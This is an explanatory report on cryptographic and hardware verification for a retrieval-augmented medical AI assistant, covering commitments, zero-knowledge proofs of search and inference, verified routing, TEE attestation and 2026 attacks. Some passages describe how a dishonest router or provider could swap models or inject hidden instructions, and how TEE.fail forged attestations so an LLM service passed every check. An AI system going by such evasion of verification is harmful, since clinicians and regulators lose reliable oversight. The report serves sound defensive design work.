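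Running Compass unchanged inside a TEE would strain the disk, because Compass was built to reduce network traffic. Onyx first reads small blocks with compressed descriptions of the vectors, rules out most candidates, and fetches full vectors only for the rest. On the 20-million-vector index, Onyx handled about 70 queries a second with a 12-millisecond delay, using one virtual processor and one unit of disk capacity. Compass in a TEE took about 160 milliseconds and needed at least four processors and eight disk units to handle about 50 queries a second. Both returned 90% of the true ten closest vectors.

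These speeds are far better than VeriANN's, but the mathematical guarantee is narrower. Rathee and colleagues prove that the disk accesses reveal nothing about the query or the stored vectors beyond public settings such as the type of operation. Their proof assumes that the chip works, that the program has no exploitable bugs and that nobody can see inside the TEE. The evidence that the search was correct comes from hardware attestation and from encryption that exposes altered disk blocks.

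Onyx also relies on a separate mechanism to stop the operator from restoring an old copy of the disk. Without it, the approved program could search last month's records and return an outdated dose, and the attestation would look the same. For a hospital that updates its records daily, this protection is as important as the choice of chip.

The table sets these designs beside Atlas.

| Design | Who owns the data | Who sees the query | What the client can check | What the client must trust |
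|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, Avramov and colleagues | The provider | The provider | The results come from the named search of the committed index | The provider's index, and that all clients have the same commitment |
| Authenticated PIR with several servers, Colombo and colleagues | An owner who gives every server a full copy | Only the client | The record is authentic, with no check on ranking | At least one server is honest |
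| Authenticated PIR with one server, Colombo and colleagues | An owner who uses an outside server | Only the client | The record matches the digest, with no check on ranking | The source of the digest |
| Authenticated PIR with test queries, Dietz and Tessaro | The provider | Only the client | The record matches the provider's digest, with no check on ranking | The provider's choice of records |
| VeriANN, Hui and colleagues | An owner who outsources an encrypted index | Only the client | The results come from the agreed approximate search of the committed index | The two servers do not collude, and the owner built the index properly |
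| Compass, Zhu and colleagues | The client | Only the client | The stored data is unaltered, and the client does the ranking | The client's own computer and software |
| Onyx, Rathee and colleagues | A user or organisation that rents the server | The program inside the TEE | The approved program is running, through attestation | The chip, the program, and separate protection against old copies |

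## Linking the proof of one stage to the next

Suppose the regulator holds two valid proofs from the technology company. One shows that a model scored 87% on the rare-disease test, and the other that a model gave the clinician a particular answer. Both proofs would be valid even if the company tested a large model and answered with a small, cheap one. In symbols, the company knows weights W with score(W) = 0.87 and weights W′ with f(W′, x) = y, but W and W′ may differ.

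In *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) describe the same gap between proofs that a company trained a model properly and proofs that a model gave an answer. Each proof confirms only that a suitable model exists. They reviewed the cryptographic tools for every stage of a model's life and found that few connect the output of one stage to the input of the next.

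### One commitment in both proofs

The company can link the two proofs by publishing a short commitment C to its weights and proving each time that the weights it used match C. If the weights W and W′ used in the two proofs were different, the company would have found two sets of weights with the same commitment, which a secure commitment scheme makes infeasible. The regulator only has to check that both proofs contain the same C.

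The proofs must also show that the company knows the weights. A hash is much shorter than a model, so many possible models share any given hash, even though nobody can find two that do. The statement "some model with hash C scores 87%" could therefore be true of a model that nobody has built. Balan and colleagues illustrate the difference between proving that something exists and proving that one knows it with SHA-256, a standard hash function with 256-bit outputs. There are twice as many 257-bit inputs as outputs, so anyone can prove that two of these inputs share an output without being able to name such a pair. The zkSNARKs used for evaluation proofs do show that the prover knows the weights.

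Checking the commitment inside a proof takes a lot of computation. In *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022), Kang and colleagues found that committing to an image model's weights by hashing took about as much computation as the inference. *Artemis* (2024) calls the check a dominant bottleneck and offers one that takes less computation. According to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025), Artemis and a related method, Apollo, bring the overhead for the image classifier VGG much closer to that of the underlying proof system.

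The same idea can join proofs of different kinds. In *LegoSNARK* (2019), Campanelli, Fiore and Querol build large proofs from small ones, each specialised for one type of calculation. For example, a proof system for matrix multiplication could be combined with one for sorting if both prove statements about the same committed values. One of the researchers told IMDEA Software (2019), their institute, that this modular approach also makes the proofs more efficient.

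### Why secure parts can fail together

A shared commitment ensures that two proofs concern the same model, but not that the protocols stay secure when they run side by side.

Canetti's *Security and Composition of Cryptographic Protocols* gives the example of a sealed-bid auction in which bidders publish commitments to their bids and open them all at the end. A commitment scheme can keep each bid secret and stop bidders from changing their bids, yet still make the auction worthless by letting a rival commit to "the other bid plus one" without knowing the other bid. The auction also needs the commitments to be independent of each other, a property that is irrelevant when there is only one commitment. Canetti also describes zero-knowledge protocols that protect a secret in a single run but reveal it to a dishonest checker who takes part in two runs at once.

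Selective failure in private retrieval is another example, since PIR and a hash check each work alone but can expose the query when combined.

Cryptographers define security by comparison with an imaginary trusted party that collects everyone's inputs and hands back only the proper results. A protocol is secure if an attacker can do no more damage to it than to this ideal version. Under the basic definition, secure protocols are guaranteed to stay secure when combined only if no two run at the same time. Canetti's *A unified framework for analyzing security of protocols* (2000) introduced a stricter standard, universal composability, which requires the comparison to hold whatever other protocols are running. An engineer can then analyse a large system as if a trusted party did one component's job, and later replace that party with the real component.

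Many tasks can't meet this standard without extra assumptions about how the system is set up, and standard zkSNARKs don't meet it automatically. *CC* (Kosba, Zhao and colleagues, 2015) presents a system that strengthens zkSNARKs so that they do. A hospital that buys a search proof from one supplier and an inference proof from another should therefore ask what each supplier's security proof assumes about other software running alongside it.

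### A chain of proofs

Balan and colleagues divide the life of a model into six stages:

1. Checking that the raw data is authentic, for example through digital signatures.
2. Selecting and processing the data for training.
3. Training the model.
4. Evaluating it.
5. Using it to answer questions (inference).
6. Unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from the trained model.

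Balan and colleagues recommend a chain of proofs in which each stage checks the commitments from the previous one, does its own work, commits to the results and proves that it did all of this correctly. They argue against covering everything in one huge proof because engineers might have to redesign it for every new architecture or data format, and the company would have to prove the training again with every answer. A proof system that suits training may also be inefficient for inference.

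Splitting a proof into parts also speeds up proofs within a single stage. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya et al., 2026) splits a proof of GPT-2 inference by model layer, making it as much as 4.83 times as fast as the 2025 baseline, zkGPT. Splitting the input text as well raises the speedup to as much as 6.84 times.

The chain of proofs has two main gaps. The first is between raw and processed data. A company may use another AI model to filter out copyrighted or obscene images before training, and it would need to prove that the filter ran correctly. It would also need to prove any other processing steps, such as decompressing images and rescaling numbers. The second gap is between training and inference, because researchers have mostly designed the proof systems for each separately.

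Balan and colleagues cite ZKAUDIT, from *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit et al., 2024), as evidence that the second gap can be closed. In ZKAUDIT, a company publishes hashes of its training data and final weights and proves that honest training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then ask for the result of any function of the data and the weights, such as whether the training set contains a certain copyrighted work. The company returns the result with a second proof, which hashes the weights again to show that they are the ones from the training proof.

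The audits cost from $108 for a copyright check to $8,456 for a comprehensive audit of how outcomes would change under different conditions, which is affordable for an occasional investigation. ZKAUDIT reveals the model's architecture, as evaluation proofs usually do, and it can't detect training data that someone poisoned before the company committed to it.

Proving less reduces the computation needed. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) ties a language model's answer to a signed, authorised training set without proving each training step. It reports generating proofs in under a second, but describes the assurance as statistical. It also notes that using approved retrieval sources doesn't show that the model was trained only on approved data, and it leaves retrieval for later work.

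The six stages cover the technology company's model, but they don't include the hospital's retrieval either. The clinician's question therefore passes through several connections between stages that Balan and colleagues did not describe.

### From the tested model to the one that answers

The proof of the 87% score and the proof of the clinician's answer should contain the same commitment. An honest company can fail this check if the two proofs use different number formats. A weight of 0.37 becomes 95 at a scale of 256, but 1,516 at a scale of 4,096. The two versions of the model behave almost identically, but their hashes are different, so the commitments don't match.

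The company could prove that both versions are correct roundings of the same original weights. Balan and colleagues mention extra proofs of this kind but say it is unclear whether they would be efficient. They add that users have to trust that the circuit in an inference proof represents the model honestly.

Using one rounded model for both the test and the live service is simpler, but clinicians then get the rounded model's answers. The startup Attestable tries to limit the loss of precision. noze reports that Attestable's prover keeps decimals for most operations and rounds to whole numbers only in matrix multiplications.

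Rounding creates another difficulty, because the result of ordinary computer arithmetic on decimals can depend on the order of the steps. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and the total rounds to 1,010. Graphics chips may change the order of additions depending on how many users they are serving. When two words are almost equally likely to come next, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

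If the company answers immediately and computes the proof later, the prover might compute a different word, leaving the company unable to prove an answer it gave honestly. A checker could tolerate small differences, but a dishonest company could exploit the tolerance. Whole-number arithmetic gives the same result in any order, which is another reason to serve the exact model that the proof covers. Models that choose words partly at random also need an agreed source of random numbers. ZKAUDIT uses public random bits with timestamps for the same purpose in training.

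Every update to the model changes the commitment, so the new version needs its own evaluation proof. Balan and colleagues found that even a system built to prove unlearning could show only that the company had removed someone's data from a model, not that users were getting the updated model.

The link between stages is harder to secure when a router, a service that sends each question to one of several models, sits between the clinician and the companies that run the models. A dishonest router could charge for a specialist medical model but use a cheaper one, add hidden instructions to the question, or alter the answer on its way back. *VERIROUTER* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that addresses all three problems.

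VeriRouter is designed for a router that chooses models by searching a private collection of sample questions, each labelled with a suitable model. If the clinician's question is closest to samples about rare diseases, those samples' models are eligible. The router commits to the collection in advance and proves that the chosen model was eligible. The model's provider signs a certificate that covers the request and the answer, so the router can't change either unnoticed.

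Proving the model selection took 21.92 seconds on average on a machine with 32 virtual processors. Most of that work happens while the model writes its answer. When the router chose a model for each message in a conversation, the whole system added 4.08 seconds to an average response of 28.68 seconds. When the router kept the same model throughout, the delay was 0.11 seconds.

A provider's certificate shows only that the provider vouches for the answer, not which weights produced it. Yao and colleagues assume that providers are honest and don't collude with the router. They say the system would need independent evidence, such as an inference proof or hardware attestation, if one company ran both the provider and the router, as the technology company in the example might. VeriRouter also doesn't test whether an eligible model performs well. An independent auditor has to inspect and endorse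 the sample questions beforehand.

### From the source to the searchable passage

The hospital's records also need a traceable origin. A laboratory can sign a test result, and the hospital can sign a discharge letter. When the hospital's software splits the letter into passages for search, a Merkle tree can show that each passage belongs to the signed letter, as long as the text is unchanged.

Changes are harder to handle because a signature on an image no longer matches after someone crops it. If editing software signs the new version, everyone has to trust the software. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that only permitted changes took place. Balan and colleagues trace rapid progress, from an early system that needed 306 seconds for an image of 128 × 128 pixels to a later one that hides parts of ultra-high-definition images in under a second. With such a tool, a hospital could black out a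 patient's name on a signed scan and prove that it had changed nothing else.

Signatures establish who vouches for a document. *TrustRAG* (Liu, Che and Li, 2026) adds a quality score, which a committee of experts assigns when the document enters the collection. Zero-knowledge proofs show that every vote comes from an authorised member and lies in the allowed range, and MPC adds up the votes without revealing them. Blockchains store hashes of the document's text, vector and score. When a search later uses the scores to rank documents, anyone can check the order by repeating the calculation from published data.

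Liu and colleagues list "Scores ≠ Truth" among their assumptions, because a high score shows only that the committee approved the document. The system can detect a missing source only if that source was on a list agreed before the search. It also can't force a service to answer. Public replay suits medical guidelines better than patient records, because anyone who repeats the ranking needs the data behind it.

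Shukla and Joshi's Proof-Carrying Answers protocol connects documents to the final text. It attaches a signature and a Merkle proof to each retrieved passage and allows a claim into the answer only if all its supporting passages pass the check. This stops forged sources, but a genuine passage may still be wrong.

A less obvious link is the one between a passage and its vector. In Atlas, Avramov and colleagues' system for proving graph searches, the commitment covers the index links and a table of passage identifiers and vectors. The table does not contain the text, so the hospital needs a separate commitment to show which text belongs to each identifier. At least one of the cluster-based systems, VERIF, does prove the link between a search result and its text.

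Someone must also check that each vector came from its passage. If the hospital's software attached the wrong vector to a record, the search would rank that record incorrectly, but every search proof would still be valid. The hospital could prove that it embedded each passage correctly, but proving this for a million passages of 400 tokens each would take over four years on one machine at the rate that Gailly and colleagues reported for GPT-2. An auditor with access to the records could instead recompute a random sample with less computation. If 1% of the vectors were wrong, checking 300 of them would reveal at least one error about 95% of the time.

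### From the snapshot to today's records

Suppose the hospital rebuilds its search index every night and corrects a dose at nine in the morning. A clinician who asks at three that afternoon gets the old dose, with a valid proof that the search of last night's snapshot was correct.

The snapshot's commitment shows which version the search used, but not whether that version was current. The signed list of approved snapshots that Qiu and colleagues suggest for V3DB would help if every entry had a date and the clinician's computer rejected any snapshot older than, say, 24 hours. Even then, the clinician could miss changes made that morning.

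Frequent updates also add work elsewhere in the chain. In VeriRouter, new reference questions or retrieval content require a new set of public commitments. If an independent auditor has to endorse each set, a hospital that updates its records hourly would need 24 endorsements a day. The auditor could endorse the update procedure once and let software approve each snapshot, but the regulator would then depend on the procedure and the software that applies it.

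No commitment can show that a snapshot is complete. If a ward forgets to submit its records, the hospital will commit to a collection without them. Liu and colleagues' agreed list of sources has the same problem. To check for missing records, an auditor would have to compare the snapshot with something outside the search system, such as the hospital's admissions register.

### From the passages to the prompt

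Avramov and colleagues say that combining Atlas with verifiable inference would let a client verify a retrieval-augmented answer from end to end. The two proofs cover the search and the model, but not the software that assembles the prompt between them. That software could drop the most relevant passage, cut one short or add an instruction to recommend a particular drug, and both proofs would still be valid.

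VeriRouter comes closest to covering this step. The router commits in advance to two collections, called banks, one of complete messages and one of short fragments. For a single question x, the permitted prompt has the form

G₀ ∥ wrap(x) ∥ G₁

where ∥ means "followed by". G₀ and G₁ are groups of messages from the first bank, such as system instructions or retrieved passages. The function wrap may put approved fragments before and after the question but must leave its words intact. The router proves that the prompt has this form, and the proof contains a commitment to the finished prompt. The same commitment appears in the provider's signed certificate, which links the approved prompt to the one the model received.

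The proof took 4.24 seconds on average, rising from 2.26 seconds for short messages to 8.06 seconds for messages of about 4,000 characters. The time hardly changed when Yao and colleagues enlarged the banks from 64 to 16,000 entries. A hospital with a million passages would need a much larger bank. The entries were also reusable messages and fragments that a language model had written for the test, not passages from a real document search.

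A more serious gap for the clinician is that the proof shows that every inserted passage belongs to an approved bank, but not that the search returned it. The router could insert an irrelevant record, or none at all, and still satisfy the rule. To close the gap, the prompt proof would have to take the committed search results as an input and require all of them to appear in the prompt. The proof also hides the prompt from the clinician, who learns only that some permitted prompt led to the answer. To trace a harmful answer, a regulator would need the router to open the commitment.

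In many cases, the clinician's computer could build the prompt itself. It would check the search proof, put the passages into a public template and send the result to the model, whose inference proof would include a hash of that text. This needs no additional zero-knowledge proof, but it works only if the clinician is allowed to see the passages and the technology company has no secret instructions to add.

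Some assistants use a language model to summarise passages or rewrite the question before passing them to the main model. VeriRouter handles only additions, so it doesn't cover these changes. Yao and colleagues suggest covering them with a separate inference proof, which would be much slower.

### From the prompt to the answer

Verifiable inference covers the last step. The proof must refer to the exact prompt. If the regulator is not allowed to read the patient's details, the proof should contain a commitment to the prompt instead of the text. Software may also filter or shorten the answer before the clinician sees it. A hash of the final text, signed by the provider, would reveal later changes.

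Generating the answer takes far longer to prove than the search. Gailly and colleagues report that DeepProve proves 86 tokens a minute for Gemma 3, so a 300-token answer takes about three and a half minutes. Atlas needs about a second to prove a search of a million short vectors. The hardware and the models differ, so the ratio of about 260 to 1 is only a rough guide. The gap is also smaller in a full RAG system with text vectors, where Atlas took up to 13.3 seconds per query.

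The roughly 2,000 tokens of retrieved passages in the prompt increase the difference further. With them, the proof would take about 27 minutes at the same rate, or 43 seconds at the rate Attestable has announced without supporting details. The text is too long for FlashProve.

Proving the whole chain therefore takes about as long as proving the inference, so speeding up the search further would hardly help the clinician. If the arithmetic is repeatable and the company keeps the exact prompt, it could send the answer first and the proof later.

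### One proof for a whole agent run

*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a single proof of a model and its tools. An AI agent alternates between writing text and calling tools, such as a calculator or a search engine, and reads each result before continuing. A dishonest provider could use a different model or invent a tool's result. Wang and colleagues describe zkAgent as the first zkSNARK system for verifying agents.

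zkAgent's main proof covers the model's work from looking up the vector for each token to choosing the next token. For each tool result, zkAgent adds a smaller proof. This is either a zkTLS proof, which shows that a text came from a particular web server over an encrypted connection, or a zkVM proof, which shows that an ordinary program ran correctly and produced the result. zkAgent then binds all of these proofs into one.

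Like DeepProve, zkAgent checks the finished text in one pass. In zkAgent, that text is a whole transcript with several rounds of tool use. The rounding has to be the same in this pass as it was when the model wrote the text piece by piece. Wang and colleagues base the rounding on the weights alone, so it doesn't change with the input, and an honest provider can always produce a valid proof.

For GPT-2 and a 512-token transcript, proving took 0.40 seconds per token, or about 3.4 minutes in total, and checking took 0.42 seconds. In a separate test on a real coding-assistant run, proving took 99.74 seconds and checking 0.28 seconds.

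Wang and colleagues report that zkAgent is 767 times as fast as zkGPT. That figure depends heavily on how zkGPT would handle a long text, because zkGPT proves one token at a time. If zkGPT took its published time of under 25 seconds for each token, zkAgent would be only about 60 times as fast. DeepProve proves 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, or one every 0.34 seconds, which is slightly faster than zkAgent, but it doesn't cover tools.

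For the medical assistant, the hospital's search would be one of the tools. A zkTLS proof could show that the passages came from the hospital's server, but not that the server searched properly. A zkVM proof could also show that the search was done properly, but it would be slow to generate. When Yao and colleagues ran graph searches in SP1, a general-purpose zkVM, each proof took 477 minutes on average, compared with 22 seconds for their specialised method. A practical version would probably need to connect zkAgent to a dedicated search proof like the one in Atlas, which again requires the two systems to share commitments.

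*VET Your Agent* (2025) addresses the same problem more flexibly. Each agent has an identity document that lists its configuration and the kind of evidence required to verify it. The evidence can be a cryptographic proof, a statement from trusted hardware or a notarised record of an encrypted web connection. Notarised records work with commercial models whose owners provide no proofs, but they show only what the company's server sent, not how the server produced it.

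Wang and colleagues describe integrity guarantees, which do not hide queries from the tool's operator. A web server has to decrypt an ordinary request before it can answer, so with zkTLS the hospital would still read the clinician's question. With private retrieval, the server returns an encrypted reply that only the clinician's computer can decrypt. That computer would then have to prove that it decrypted the reply correctly and put the resulting passage into the prompt unchanged.

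## Attested hardware and mixed trust assumptions

For the medical assistant, proofs linked by commitments take minutes per answer, and the systems described so far don't prove the whole route from search results to prompt. Secure hardware can avoid both problems. The hospital and the technology company can run the search, the prompt-building software and the language model inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), and the clinician's computer can check a statement signed by the chip about which programs are running there. The programs run at close to normal speed, and ordinary code carries the passages from the search to the model, but the clinician has to trust the chip.

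### From the chip's key to the clinician

Before it sends a question, the clinician's computer relies on a chain with four links.

1. The chip's key. The manufacturer gives each processor a secret key and certifies the matching public key. On Intel servers, a small program signed by Intel holds the secret key and uses it to certify another key, which signs the reports.
2. The measurement. When the TEE starts, the hardware hashes the program loaded into it. The chip then signs a report containing this hash (the "measurement"), a random number that the clinician's computer has just sent, and a public key that the program created inside the TEE. The random number stops the operator from reusing last week's report.
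3. The source code. A hash means nothing to a reader, so the company publishes the program's source code. Anyone who compiles it should get a program with the same hash. This works only if compiling gives an identical file on every machine, which takes some care, because many tools insert the date.
4. The user. The clinician's computer checks the certificate, the random number and the measurement. It then encrypts the question with the public key from the report, so that only the measured program can read it.

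Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a separation of roles in which the cloud provider runs the chip, the processor maker secures it, and the customer controls the data.

South's thesis has a chapter on private retrieval that uses both TEEs and MPC to protect private data while still allowing updates and verification. In the medical example, the hospital would release its key to an approved program, which would decrypt the records inside the TEE, compare the vectors in the ordinary way and return the closest passages. The program could also sign a list of the records it used, which is what South means by auditability in retrieval. Correcting a dose would mean replacing one encrypted record, without distributing new shares or preparing a search proof again. The program would still need protection against an operator who watches which parts of the disk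 it reads, as in Onyx.

### What a valid attestation leaves open

A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does. Software that copied every question to an unprotected log would still produce a valid attestation. Someone has to read the source code, and there is more of it now that server TEEs have moved from small isolated programs to whole virtual machines, each with its own operating system.

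The measurement may also leave out data that the program loads later. If the program accepts any file of weights, the technology company can replace the model that scored 87% with a smaller one without changing the measurement. To prevent this, the program has to hash the weights and the index snapshot when it loads them, and either include the hashes in the report or refuse files that don't match. The clinician's computer can then compare those hashes with the commitments in the evaluation proof.

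The hardware measures the program when it starts. If an intruder exploits a bug an hour later, the program may behave differently, but its measurement will not change.

### Private AI clouds in use

Several large companies run AI services on this model, but they differ in what they let outsiders inspect. When Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, it committed to publishing the software image of every production release and listing each release in a public log. A user's device sends a request only to a server whose attestation matches a listed release. Researchers can run the images on their own Macs, but Apple released source code for only some components.

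Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 with a technical description and a review by the security firm NCC Group. A review covers only the version examined, so users can't determine from it alone what the service is running a year later.

*Private AI* (Sun and Guzzo, 2026) presents TikTok's Private Verifiable Compute, with a private chatbot as an example. The design is meant to give staff no privileged access, let users control the encryption key and separate a person's identity from their request. TikTok published the code in December 2025, and independent reviewers can request an attestation. Anyone can search the code for a hidden log, but a company could publish one program and run another, so they also have to confirm that the live service's measurement matches a build of the published code.

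These services separate the roles less than the general description suggests. Apple designs the chips, writes the software and operates the servers. Users can check much of what Apple publishes, but no independent chip maker vouches for the attestation.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small security company disclosed a set of attacks on server TEEs. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) reports three findings relevant here.

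- They extracted attestation keys from current Intel servers that were fully updated and that Intel's own system rated as trusted. With such a key, an attacker can sign a report for any program, including one that runs with no protection.
- On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted signing keys from software inside a protected virtual machine. That is a serious breach of secrecy, but the keys were not the chip's own attestation keys.
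- After defeating the Intel attestation, they presented an Nvidia graphics chip's attestation from a different computer as their own, and the checking software accepted it. A chat service for a language model then passed every check while running outside any TEE.

The Nvidia result has the same cause as the gap between evaluation and inference proofs. A language model usually needs both a main processor and a graphics chip, and each produces its own attestation report. Even if both reports look valid, the clinician needs evidence that they come from the same machine. In this case, that evidence depended on the Intel report, which the attackers could forge.

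Chuang and colleagues also attacked a blockchain network whose servers all shared one master key. They obtained that key through a single server without touching its attestation key, so better protection for attestation keys would not have prevented this. A hospital that gave the same decryption key to 50 TEEs would face a similar risk, because one compromised machine would expose all the records.

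The attacks require physical access to the server. Earlier work had put the price of suitable equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the work applies to three recent generations of its server processors and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position, and AMD plans no mitigations.

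The manufacturers' position is consistent, since they designed server TEEs for data centres whose operators guard the machines. But many customers buy TEEs because they don't want to trust the operator. If the technology company keeps the servers in its own building, it has unlimited physical access to them, and the clinician wants to hide the question from that same company. If the company rents machines from a large cloud provider, a dishonest employee of the company would first have to get into the provider's data centre.

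Intel told the researchers that it cannot repair current processors with an update, and Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. A checker that accepts any genuine Intel chip can be fooled with a key taken from a machine anywhere. By 2026, some operators had started to check where a machine is as well as what it runs. A stricter approach is to accept only particular processors known to be in secure buildings. With both measures, the clinician must also trust whoever guards the building.

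### When assumptions add up

A designer might use a different tool at each step. Suppose two servers search the hospital's records with VeriANN, and a language model in a TEE reads the passages and produces a zero-knowledge proof of its answer. The search is private and correct only if the two servers do not collude, the prompt stays secret only if the chip works, and the proof is convincing only if its mathematical assumptions hold. The system can guarantee that nobody saw the question and that the right model read the right passages only if all three conditions are met.

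If each of the three assumptions has a 5% chance of failing over ten years, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. Replacing one tool with a stronger one raises that chance, but adding a fourth step with its own assumption lowers it.

One reply, based on South's proposal to layer tools, is that a second tool can still protect the system when the first fails. If the failures are independent, two protections that each have a 5% chance of failure would both fail only 0.25% of the time. Whether this reply works depends on how the tools are arranged and which property they protect.

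| Arrangement | Property | What has to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Private search by two servers, then a model in a TEE | Secrecy of the question | Either non-collusion or the chip |
| Records and query split between two servers, each inside a TEE | Secrecy of the question | Both non-collusion and the chips |
| Inference proof produced inside a TEE, with both checked | Correctness of the answer | Both the proof system and the chip |
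| Inference proof produced inside a TEE | Secrecy of the prompt | Either the chip or the proof's ability to hide its inputs |

If the TEE fails, a sound proof still lets a verifier detect a false answer. But the prover needs the prompt in readable form, so a broken TEE reveals the prompt with or without a proof. Publishing the proof also adds a risk to secrecy, because a faulty prover could leak part of the prompt through it.

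A backup safeguard helps only if the verifier requires it. For example, an update server could sign software with both an old scheme and a new one. If hospital computers require both signatures, an attacker must break both schemes, but if they accept either, the attacker needs to break only the weaker one. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) similarly argues that replacing old signatures protects a system only once it no longer accepts any vulnerable root of trust.

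The two protections also need different causes of failure. If two search servers each run in a TEE, their operators would have to collude and also defeat their own hardware to break both protections. But operators who are willing to collude also have physical access to their own machines, and TEE.fail showed that the extra equipment they would need is cheap. The chance of a double failure could therefore be much higher than 0.25%. Placing the servers in guarded data centres run by other companies would restore some independence.

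The pessimistic argument is therefore right for a system that uses each tool at a different step. Layering works when two tools protect the same property of the same data, the checker requires both, and no single dishonest party can defeat both.

### Flaws in the proofs themselves

A proof system can also fail without any advance in mathematics. The protocol may have a design mistake, the circuit may describe the wrong calculation, or the software that checks proofs may skip a step.

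Circuit mistakes are easy to make because a circuit allows everything its constraints don't forbid. For example, the search proofs use the formula y = (1 − b)x₀ + bx₁, which selects x₀ when b is 0 and x₁ when b is 1. The circuit needs a separate constraint, b(1 − b) = 0, to ensure that b is 0 or 1. If a programmer forgets it, b can be 5, and with x₀ = 10 and x₁ = 20 the formula gives y = 60. The proof would be valid even though 60 is not one of the options.

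Ordinary testing can miss such a fault because honest provers always use 0 or 1 and get the right result. Outsiders may not notice it later either, because a proof of a false statement passes the same check as an honest one and the values that would reveal the problem are hidden.

Computer-checked proofs like those Anthropic used for FlashProve can rule out errors in a protocol's design, but not a mismatch between that design and the running code. A second, independently written proof system would be a true backup against such a mismatch because both systems would protect the correctness of the same answer, but it would require more computation.

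If a flaw is discovered in the software, the technology company can prove the 87% score again with a corrected version, provided it has kept the weights and the test answers. The regulator can compare the commitment in the new proof with the one the company originally published. This prevents the company from substituting a better model, as long as the commitment scheme is still secure.

### Weaknesses found with AI in 2026

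Several results in 2026 showed that AI models can find mathematical weaknesses in cryptographic schemes, so it is unclear whether the tools described here are still secure.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two main attacks. The model Claude Mythos Preview found a faster attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. Finding the attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. It cuts the expected work for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The model also sped up the best attack on a shortened version of AES (7 rounds of scrambling instead of the full 10), the most widely used symmetric cipher, by a factor of 200 to 800.

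Neither attack affects the systems in this field, since nobody had deployed HAWK and full AES remains unbroken. Anthropic also reported a smaller but more relevant result, which improved attacks on Poseidon, a hash function designed for use inside zero-knowledge proofs, by less than a factor of ten. That removes at most about 3 bits from a security level that designers commonly set at 128 bits, so this result does not endanger commitments made with Poseidon.

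In November, Anthropic shared results about lattices with cryptographers. Lattices are the mathematical structures behind most homomorphic encryption and single-server PIR. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, distinguishes structured lattices, whose algebraic patterns make keys smaller and calculations faster, from unstructured lattices, which lack these patterns and give an attacker less to exploit.

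Anthropic found a new attack on some structured-lattice problems, but it needs a large quantum computer. CIRG estimates that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest versions of NIST's standards, making it much less efficient than earlier attacks. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) also concludes that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured-lattice problems, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind them.

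The distinction between structured and unstructured lattices matters for private search because SimplePIR, the basis of VeriSimplePIR, uses unstructured lattices, while Apple's encrypted photo search uses structured ones. CIRG's estimate for the NIST standards doesn't carry over directly to homomorphic encryption, because the new attack improves most as each structured block of numbers grows. NIST's standards use small blocks and add more of them for higher security, whereas homomorphic encryption generally uses much larger blocks. No practical attack follows from this, but it gives designers of homomorphic encryption systems a reason to seek a separate estimate.

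The undisclosed weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December could matter more. The companies found them separately and say the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results. Both now intend to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

They did not name the affected schemes, so outsiders have looked for clues in the advice that the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued the same week. It told organisations to look for certain algorithms, including pairing-based cryptography and most elliptic curves other than the large curves P-384 and P-521. Valsorda infers that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, is more cautious. The NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each type, so an algorithm's absence from its list does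 not in itself mean that the algorithm is insecure.

If Valsorda is right, both halves of the proposed system would be affected. Ezkl, the toolkit used for the first evaluation proofs, relies on pairing-based cryptography on a curve of about this size. An attacker who could solve the underlying problem could recover the secret numbers from its public ceremony and forge proofs. Intel's attestation reports are signed with P-256, one of the curves in question, while AMD's use P-384, which the NSA still accepts as a stopgap. Proof systems that rely only on hash functions would be unaffected.

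Proof systems can also be easier to fix than attestation hardware. A company can change its proof system through a software update and issue new proofs. The NSA (2026) warns that the cryptography in hardware roots of trust may be difficult to update during a device's life and that some equipment may need replacing. A hospital that plans to use servers for five years therefore has to consider their signature scheme before buying them.

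CIRG recommends hybrids that combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, and designs that let engineers replace a scheme quickly. For an encrypted connection, a hybrid derives the key from two separate exchanges, so an eavesdropper has to break both. This kind of layering works because both exchanges protect the secrecy of the same message and neither side can skip one.

### How long the protection has to last

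If the regulator checks an evaluation proof in December 2026 and keeps a reliable record of the check, an attack discovered in 2030 does not undermine the result, as long as nobody could have forged the proof in 2026. A proof that the regulator first opens in 2031 is weaker evidence, because someone may have forged it after the attack became known.

Secrecy has to last much longer, because a question about a child's genetic disease may stay sensitive for 80 years. If the hospital takes two more years to replace its encryption, until about 2028, the old scheme will have to resist attack until roughly 2108 to protect the last question sent under it. Updating the encryption can't protect copies that eavesdroppers have already made, and the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

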